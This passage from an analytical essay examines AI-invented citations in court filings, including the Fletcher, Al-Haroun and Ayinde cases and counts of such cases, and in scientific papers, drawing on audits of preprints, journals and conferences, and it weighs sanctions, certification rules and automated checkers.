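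Elrod wrote that hallucinations now often take this form instead of more recognisable fake cases. One would expect this from better models, since they can recall the citation of a well-known case like *Fox* more easily than a particular sentence from page 836.

The judges also listed five misstatements. The brief said that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld one. Three other decisions contained nothing that matched the points Hersh cited them for. The fifth misstatement was about the lawsuit itself, and Hersh could have corrected it from the case file without legal research. The brief said that nobody had ever served a formal motion for sanctions, but Bridgecrest had served one at least 21 days before filing it.

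### Hersh's explanations

In December 2025 the court ordered Hersh to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. In her reply, she gave "publicly available versions of the cases" as her source and said she had thought them accurate. She did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent her a list of questions.

Hersh then named six sources. Google Scholar has no case summaries. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do, so the judges read their summaries of the cases in the brief and found none of the false quotations. Casetext and vLex are AI products, and Elrod wrote that if the quotations came from there, it was misleading to call the sources publicly available versions of the cases.

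When the judges asked directly about AI, Hersh admitted using it but said it had only helped her organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She said the quotations came from "paraphrased summaries" that she had mistaken for the courts' own words, but she did not produce any of these summaries. Summaries of other cases also could not explain the false statements about her own case. The judges concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief, had not checked it, and had probably used AI again in her response to them.

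The Fifth Circuit judges accepted that Hersh first learned of the errors from their order. The case is therefore a clear example of overreliance, but it offers little evidence of overtrust. A lawyer who never opens the cited decisions may be sure that the quotations are right, or may not have thought about it. The judges did not have to decide which, because, unlike Castel in *Mata*, they did not need to find bad faith. They could rely on a rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", which includes misrepresenting the law.

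### Why knowing about the risk was not enough

Elrod wrote that if not knowing the risks of filing unchecked AI text had ever been an excuse for a lawyer, "it is certainly no longer so". She added that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

Hersh had also received a personal warning. In June 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Texas found that she had acted recklessly in another case. He imposed no fine but suggested that similar conduct would probably bring one. Hersh then swore, as her firm's managing attorney, that the firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. She filed the *Fletcher* reply brief about three months later.

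Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a case in which ignorance is an even less likely explanation. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that some of his quotations were invented, he filed a new version that dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. The court fined him $2,500. He knew that AI tools invent things and, by then, that one had done so in his own filing, but correcting the argument would have meant reading the decisions.

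### Who appears in Charlotin's database

Elrod said the problem was "getting worse—not better" and cited the database of Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, which then listed 239 American cases involving lawyers. Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

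Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Of the American cases, 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. Training courses and professional guidance are unlikely to reach people who represent themselves.

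Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 to see which lawyers get caught. Half of the 129 law firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40 per cent had up to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. Pfefferkorn suggests that AI tools must look like a godsend to overworked lawyers with little support. But she did not compare these shares with the make-up of the profession, so they do not show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to make the mistake. Lawyers in large firms may also have colleagues who catch it before the filing reaches a judge.

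Vaquill found that the database names the tool responsible in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, as in *United States v. Farris*. A firm that forbids ChatGPT for research would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

People without lawyers make up an even larger share in a Canadian count. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 for wording that judges use when they cannot find a case. The search found at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions by 42 courts and tribunals. People representing themselves had submitted them in 87 of the decisions, or 78 per cent. The number of such decisions rose from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with 24 more in the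 first ten weeks of 2026. In 29 of the 111, the court did not establish that AI was the source.

### What the counts cannot show

All these figures count published decisions, which are the last step in a chain. If N is the number of filings that people write with AI, e the share that contain a false citation, d the chance that somebody notices, and r the chance that the court then mentions it in a decision that a researcher can find, then

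count = N · e · d · r

Only the count of cases is known, and very different situations could produce the same count. In a hypothetical example, a million AI-assisted filings would produce 2,000 cases if 2 per cent contained errors and one in ten of those were discovered and published. So would 200,000 filings if 1 per cent contained errors and all of those were discovered and published. The first situation is far worse because 18,000 faulty filings would remain undetected.

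A rising count may also have several causes. More people are using AI to write filings. FindLaw describes a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 18 per cent of sampled complaints from 2026 tested positive for AI use. The study also found a considerable rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers. Judges may have become better at noticing fake cases, which would raise the count even if filings had not changed. The shift towards false quotations would lower the count, because false quotations are harder to notice than fake cases.

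Even the decisions that discuss the problem are hard to count. UNC Law Library reported that in early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning notice to 889 and Westlaw to 797. Macintosh Zheng calls his figure a minimum, partly because 54 of the Canadian decisions did not identify the fictitious cases. He is developing a citation checker, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but that does not affect the point that these decisions are hard to count.

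Totals for the United Kingdom depend on what each count includes. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee reports that he had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 for England and Wales in 2026 alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), this smaller count also covers other problems with AI, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot on a victim's statement.

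Some observers find the totals reassuring. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the known cases are a tiny fraction of American litigation, but considers the undetected ones more dangerous. Either may be right. The total number of lawsuits is the wrong comparison, though, because most lawsuits probably contain no AI-written research, and nobody knows how many do.

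### Al-Haroun: relying on a client's research

A lawyer can file invented citations without using a chatbot. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales decided two cases involving invented citations in a joint judgment by Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In the second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the solicitor Abid Hussain relied, without checking it, on legal research that his client, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations that reached the court, 18 were to decisions that did not exist.

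As with LoDuca in *Mata*, a warning addressed to ChatGPT users would not have reached the lawyer responsible for the filing. But LoDuca had relied on another lawyer, while Hussain relied on his own client, who was paying him for his legal knowledge. Sharp held that lawyers have the same duty to check whether they do the research with AI themselves or rely on someone else who has, just as they must check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search.

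In the first matter, *Ayinde*, the barrister Sarah Forey argued for a man who wanted temporary housing while the council reviewed a decision against him. She cited cases that did not exist, and she also misstated the Housing Act by one word, which turned a power into a duty. She gave the right section number but wrote that the Act "requires" a council to provide the housing, when it says that the council "may" do so.

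Sharp found "no shortage" of professional guidance. The barristers' regulator had written about *Mata* in October 2023, and guidance from the solicitors' regulator and the Bar Council followed within about three months. She asked the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that the court would inquire about those measures in future cases. She also wrote that public criticism alone would rarely be enough, and that judges should usually refer the lawyer to the regulator.

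The lawyer's beliefs matter more for contempt of court, the next most serious consequence, which can bring up to two years in prison. Negligence is not enough for contempt, because the lawyer must have known the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. A lawyer who had doubts about the citations and filed them anyway may therefore be in contempt. One who trusted them completely is not, but can still face action from the regulator.

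The problem continued in England after the judgment. The 2026 cases that Bot Mutiny describes include a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

### Court orders with invented authority

Judges have made the same mistake. In May 2026, the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras* and sent the case back. Charlotin's database lists both a lawyer and a judge as the source of one invented case and one misstated rule. This suggests that the invention passed from the lawyer's filing into the judge's ruling, but the entry does not include that detail. For a January 2026 case in the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, the database lists only a judge as the source of four invented cases.

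Such entries are rare. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted four involving American judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings.

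A false citation in an order can do more harm than one in a brief. The opposing lawyer and the judge can catch a mistake in a brief before it affects anyone, but an order takes effect at once, and the losing side may have to appeal to correct it. The order also gives the fake case a court's authority, since a lawyer who later searches for the case may find a real ruling that cites it.

### Rules about AI and rules about citations

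Soon after *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare it or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the 13 comments it received called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. The judges dropped the rule and posted a reminder on their website. In *Fletcher*, Elrod still considered the existing rules "well equipped" for such cases, although the problem had grown since. The rules gave the court ample power to punish Hersh, but that does not show that they prevent such filings.

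The Supreme Court of Florida chose a different kind of rule in May 2026. Several local courts had begun requiring people to disclose their use of AI, in different ways. Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) forbids those local requirements and replaces them with one statewide sentence. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The sentence does not mention AI, so it covers invented cases from any source, and nobody has to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI.

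Florida's new sentence is also stricter than the rule's long-standing wording, which has signers represent that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new sentence has no such qualification, so someone who sincerely believes a fake case is real has still made a false representation. After a hearing, judges may respond with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. It is less clear what "accurately cited" covers. Hersh gave the correct volume and page for *Fox v. Vice*, and a lawyer in her position could argue that the citation was accurate even though the quotation was not.

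The argument for such rules is strongest for people without lawyers. They may never have heard of the general duties that lawyers learn in training, and a sentence above the signature line lets them see what to check before they sign. Macintosh Zheng objects that certification fails for these same people. Ontario makes parties certify that every case they cite is "authentic", and a person who does not know that AI tools invent cases will sign in good faith. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose AI use, but a judge can't tell from a disclosure whether the citations are real.

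LoDuca swore to the truth of a filing whose cases he had not read, and Hersh signed her brief under rules that already required accuracy, so requiring one more signature would probably not have stopped either lawyer. The requirement may still make punishment simpler, because a judge applying Florida's rule does not have to ask what the lawyer believed.

Another approach is to demand copies of the sources. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Shay Elbaum that everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. A federal judge in Montana has already ordered one man without a lawyer to file paper copies of every authority. Requiring copies has an advantage over certification because a person who tries to print a nonexistent case will usually discover the problem. It doesn't stop someone determined to carry on, as Schwartz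 showed when he submitted ChatGPT's text of *Varghese*.

### The suspension of Arleesha Wilson

Ohio lawyer Arleesha Wilson received a similar order after suing the city of Cleveland on behalf of a security company. In 2025 the city reported that four of the cases in her brief did not exist, and the federal judge gave her until September to supply copies or explain why she could not. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names but different years or courts, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked.

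The judge ordered Wilson to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. On 24 November the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely.

This outcome is much harsher than Hersh's, but it was for more than four fake cases. The complaint covered five clients, including one whose losses in a dispute over a roof led a court to award $625,000 against Wilson for malpractice. Her dishonesty about the citations also counted against her. Judges in other cases have likewise based the penalty partly on what the lawyer did after the fake citations were found. Vaquill quotes a June 2026 decision, *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, but wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

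Penalties of this kind give lawyers a good reason to confess. They do less to make lawyers check a brief beforehand, because those who expect no errors don't think they will have to explain any.

### Automatic citation checkers

Software can make the first check, whether a cited case exists, almost effortless. Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free Citation Lookup that finds the case at a given citation, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool shows whether a case exists and where to read it, but not whether it supports the point it is cited for.

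The table applies this to errors from *Mata* and *Fletcher*.

| Error | Example | Simplest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese* | Look up the citation |
| Invented quotation | The sentence credited to *Fox v. Vice* | Search the decision for the exact words |
| Misstated decision | *Lewis*, which upheld a penalty and did not reverse one | Read the decision |
| False statement about the lawsuit | "No formal Rule 11 motion was ever served" | Look in the case file |

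Looking up each cited case would have caught all seven non-existent cases in the *Mata* brief, but probably nothing in *Fletcher*, where the cited decisions were real. Software could search each decision for the quoted words, which needs no legal judgement and would have exposed the 15 quotations attributed to court decisions. Checking for misstatements is harder to automate, because a program has to understand what a court decided.

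Courts could run such checks on every filing, which would address Macintosh Zheng's complaint that the system has no checkpoint between the AI's output and the courtroom. It would also help people who do not know to check. But lawyers may treat a clean result as proof that the brief is sound, and stop reading the cases.

### Have penalties deterred anyone?

In December 2025, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025) argued that even severe sanctions had not deterred people, because Charlotin had added 251 cases in about two months. The count alone cannot show this. If twice as many people use AI for filings but the number of cases grows by only half, the average user has become more careful or has better tools.

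In 2026, however, the number of cases Charlotin recorded fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Part of this fall may disappear, because he often learns of decisions late. His database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, but subtracting the 2026 figures from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026, so he must have added about 230 of them later. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, not to penalties.

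Langham's figures for the United States allow a rough test of whether penalties are working. Better models should help everyone, while fines and discipline mainly threaten lawyers, so if penalties were working, lawyers' share of the cases should fall.

| American cases in Charlotin's database | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
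| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share hardly changed. This is weak evidence against deterrence, since lawyers may have started using AI faster than other people while also becoming more careful.

In the last two rows, the proportion of cases with a monetary sanction halved and the proportion with a referral fell by almost three quarters. This does not support Langham's claim that judges' patience has "evaporated", although some of the 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a decision on penalties. Even so, the typical result in the database is a warning, and the largest awards, such as the $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, are exceptions.

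A lawyer who thought only about money would have little reason to check. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. Suppose a lawyer puts the chance of a false citation in a brief at 10 per cent and the chance that somebody notices it at 50 per cent. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × (158/587) × $3,000, or about $40, which is less than the cost of reading one decision at most lawyers' rates. Embarrassment, the loss of clients and the risk of suspension should weigh far more, but they too give a lawyer reason to check only if the lawyer suspects that something might be wrong.

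The client's case may not suffer either. Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". Jaffer was one of them. In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the $33,000 penalty that Hersh's brief had challenged, weeks after listing the false quotations in that brief.

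## Invented references in scientific papers

Peer reviewers, mostly unpaid volunteers from the same field, gain nothing by looking up a paper's references, whereas a lawyer usually has an opponent who gains from finding a false citation. A list of known cases, like Charlotin's for the courts, would therefore miss most of the invented references in scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the total, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

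The papers came from four online archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical articles from peer-reviewed journals, and the researchers used a 10 per cent sample of these.

### Estimating the total

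Software first extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large publication catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This found 95.1 per cent of the references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54 per cent without a match. The researchers looked these up on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing a work with that title.

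Some references still had no match, but this was also true of papers written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Authors cite obscure works, and software garbles titles. The unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then rose, so Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error and attribute only the excess to language models. In simplified form,

invented references in month t ≈ (uₜ − u₀) · Nₜ

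where u₀ is the unmatched share before language models were in wide use, uₜ is the share in month t, and Nₜ is the number of references that month.

Suppose that 5 references in 1,000 had no match before 2023 and 9 in 1,000 have none now. About four of those nine are probably invented, but these rates don't show which four. Each of the nine has a 44 per cent chance of being invented, which is far too low to accuse an author. Similarly, estimates of excess deaths in a heatwave show how many more people died than usual, but not which deaths the heat caused.

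The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed equally common after 2022. If authors began citing more works that the catalogues do not cover, some of the excess would be real publications. However, the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the researchers' explanation. The method also misses some invented references, such as a real title with made-up authors or a fake work that several papers already cite. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider their estimates a likely minimum.

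### The results for 2025

The first two columns of figures show the estimates for August 2025. The last two show how much the share of papers with unmatched references grew over the study period, in percentage points.

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Growth in papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
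| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

These rates are far below the 11.4 to 56.8 per cent that Naser measured in the laboratory, because authors find many references without a model and remove some of the false ones. SSRN has the highest rate but a low count, which implies that it contributed only about 40,000 references that month. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total. Its count of 8,140 must have been scaled up from the sample, which is too small to contain that many invented references in one month.

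Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. They measured the trend only to August and assumed it continued to the end of the year, so the figure is better stated as roughly 150,000.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer AI tools, which search the web and compile references automatically, may be the cause. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, instead pointed to publication delays, telling 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. That delay is too short to explain the full 18 months, and it cannot explain why preprints show a similar pattern. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. If Zhao and colleagues are right, giving models access to search has not prevented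 the problem and may have made people more willing to let a model write the reference list.

### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

Most of the growth in the table comes from papers with a few unmatched references, not from a few careless authors with mostly fake reference lists. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references grew about 35 times as much as the share with at least half unmatched. An invented reference therefore usually appears among many real ones, and a reader who looks up three or four references will probably find nothing wrong.

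Papers with invented references tended to come from less experienced researchers. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers the last-named author had published by 2022 and compared this with similar papers from the same field and time. Last-named authors who cited invented work had published 62 per cent less on arXiv, 73 per cent less on SSRN and 27 per cent less in PubMed Central. Small teams and people writing alone also had higher rates of invented references. A newcomer knows fewer papers in the field and is less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people who might notice.

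By 2025 these authors had almost caught up with their peers in output. Their output had grown 1.3 to 3.1 times as much as their peers', depending on the archive. This fits the idea that language models help inexperienced researchers write more papers, though the study did not observe how anyone wrote them.

The names in invented references were also less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher. Those that did match tended to belong to researchers who were already prominent, with 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than the researchers credited in comparable real references. Men's names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points. One would expect these patterns if a model fills the author field with likely names. The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, which suggests that models may influence whom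 scientists cite even when every source exists.

### A much lower count in medicine

Topaz and colleagues published another audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They searched nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in a single month.

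The difference probably comes mostly from which references each team checked. Topaz's team checked only those with a PubMed identifier, the number that the American index of medical literature gives each article it lists. HealthDay reports that this excluded 23 per cent of all references. An article that does not exist should have no such number, so the team probably left out most of the invented references. Practical Neurology points out that the team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were really invented, but not how many invented references it had missed.

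The trend in the *Lancet* audit is more useful than its total. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports fabricated references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise seems to have continued past August 2025, as Zhao and colleagues assumed.

### Audits of conference papers

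Computer scientists publish much of their work at peer-reviewed conferences. Each conference accepts few enough papers that auditors can check suspicious references by hand and identify individual fakes.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28 per cent) to 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent). At NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers, about 1 per cent of those it scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared papers from four conferences in 2021 and 2025 and found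 invented references in up to 6 per cent of the 2025 papers at some conferences.

Not all of these errors come from language models. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 56,381 papers on AI and computer security and found untraceable references in 1.61 per cent of those from 2025. The average for 2020 to 2024 was already 0.89 per cent, and most of that period came before the sharp rise in Zhao and colleagues' data, so the 2025 figure includes ordinary mistakes as well.

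Automatic checks also raise many false alarms. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people took about a month to check them and found 739 invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30. Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted one of these 30, which had a real title and the right conference but listed entirely wrong authors.

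*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) made the most extreme correction. Its first version reported a rate of 17 per cent in surveys of language model research, but this came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. A second check, using the papers' source files, found a rate of about 0.14 per cent.

Several suspicious references in a paper are stronger evidence of invention than one. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 5 per cent of papers with one suspicious reference and 77 per cent of those with four or more.

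### Past the moderators and reviewers

Moderators decide whether a preprint is suitable before it appears on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found a much higher rate of invented references in them, 2.2 per cent by August 2025, but they estimate that 78.8 per cent of all invented references passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the manuscripts containing the rest for other faults.

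To test whether journals catch invented references, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked the published versions. They estimate that 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there, which means that reviewers, editors and authors had together removed only about one in seven. The sample includes only papers that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any invented references that journals stopped by rejecting the whole paper.

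Peer reviewers seldom look for invented references. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers, who treated citations as a low priority and checked only some of them. The researchers also read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences. Only one conference told reviewers to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a source supports a claim. In Xu and colleagues' survey, which had 94 usable responses, 76.7 per cent of reviewers did not check references thoroughly and 41.5 per cent of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

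Like the readers in the trust experiments, reviewers mostly accept a well-formed reference without checking it, which is reasonable given their limited time. At the 2025 rate that Sakai and colleagues found, a reviewer would have to check about 1,600 references across 39 papers to find one paper with an invented reference. At a minute per reference, that would take 27 hours.

Authors who check their references can still miss a fake. Topaz told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools invent sources and checked the references, but he missed a false one that the chatbot had added, and the journal's editor questioned it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that in an editorial by a higher education journal's own editors, at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong authors or journal.

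Once invented references are published, they make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar includes entries based only on other papers' references, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. An author who searches for the title may find such an entry and conclude that the work exists, as a lawyer briefly could with *Varghese* in Westlaw and Lexis. Finding the document itself is a safer check than finding an entry for it.

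### Rejections, bans and corrections

Conferences responded most forcefully. In November 2025, ICLR, another major AI conference, announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it (ICLR, 2025). It then checked its submissions' references automatically. The check wrongly flagged some real works, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR (2026) reports that it rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let authors appeal.

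ACL ran its check later, after accepting papers for its 2026 conference. The organisers rejected over 100 papers that cited non-existent work, although some authors might already have made travel plans. The papers had to go through the normal resubmission process. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors are responsible for every reference, and invented ones violate the conference's code of conduct.

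In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, according to 404 Media. Tay, a university librarian, noted that the chair of arXiv's computer science section announced the ban in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. One likely reason, judging from the audits, is that proving even a few hundred flagged references are fake takes many hours. By November arXiv had also limited how many papers one person may submit, which Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms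 deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, describes as part of a wider debate about low-quality AI papers.

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, though in many cases they may not have known about the problem. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. PLOS was still considering a reference check across all its journals.

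Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it and retractions would make other authors more careful. Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental. He would retract a paper like the one in his audit where 18 of the 30 references were invented, but 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two.

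Topaz's position suits published papers better, since retracting a sound experiment over one background reference would remove good evidence along with the bad reference. Sakai and colleagues add that an author may have copied an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so its presence does not prove that the author used AI. They oppose automatic penalties and want authors to have a tool for checking their papers before submitting them. An author who copied an invented reference still cited a paper without opening it, but that fault was common before language models existed.

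### Why a lawyer's citations get more scrutiny

Avianca's lawyers had good reason to look up *Varghese*, because their client would win if the argument that rested on it failed. Reviewers of scientific papers have less reason to check references, because most only provide background and a reviewer who finds a fake one gets no reward. A researcher with a rival theory might want to check, but conferences and journals don't assign such a reviewer to every paper.

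Systematic screening changes the author's incentive more than a harsher penalty would. Suppose an author thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a paper contains an invented reference, and that losing the paper would waste 200 hours of work. If the chance that anyone discovers the reference and acts on it is 2 per cent, close to the share of affected papers on which publishers had acted, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.02 × 200 hours, or about 7 minutes. If a conference checks every paper and catches 80 per cent of the fakes, the expected loss is almost five hours. Looking up forty titles might take one hour, which is worthwhile only if the conference screens papers. As with lawyers, the incentive works only on authors who suspect that something could be wrong.

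Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science, because they think the law lacks comparable means of verification. They did not measure this, and their reasoning is doubtful for court decisions, which lawyers can look up in large databases or with free tools. Charlotin's count of court cases cannot show whether they are right, because it includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented references.

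An opponent is even more useful for catching false attributions, which a title search will not reveal. Fang and colleagues give an example from before ChatGPT. A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotic drugs. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20 per cent of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.
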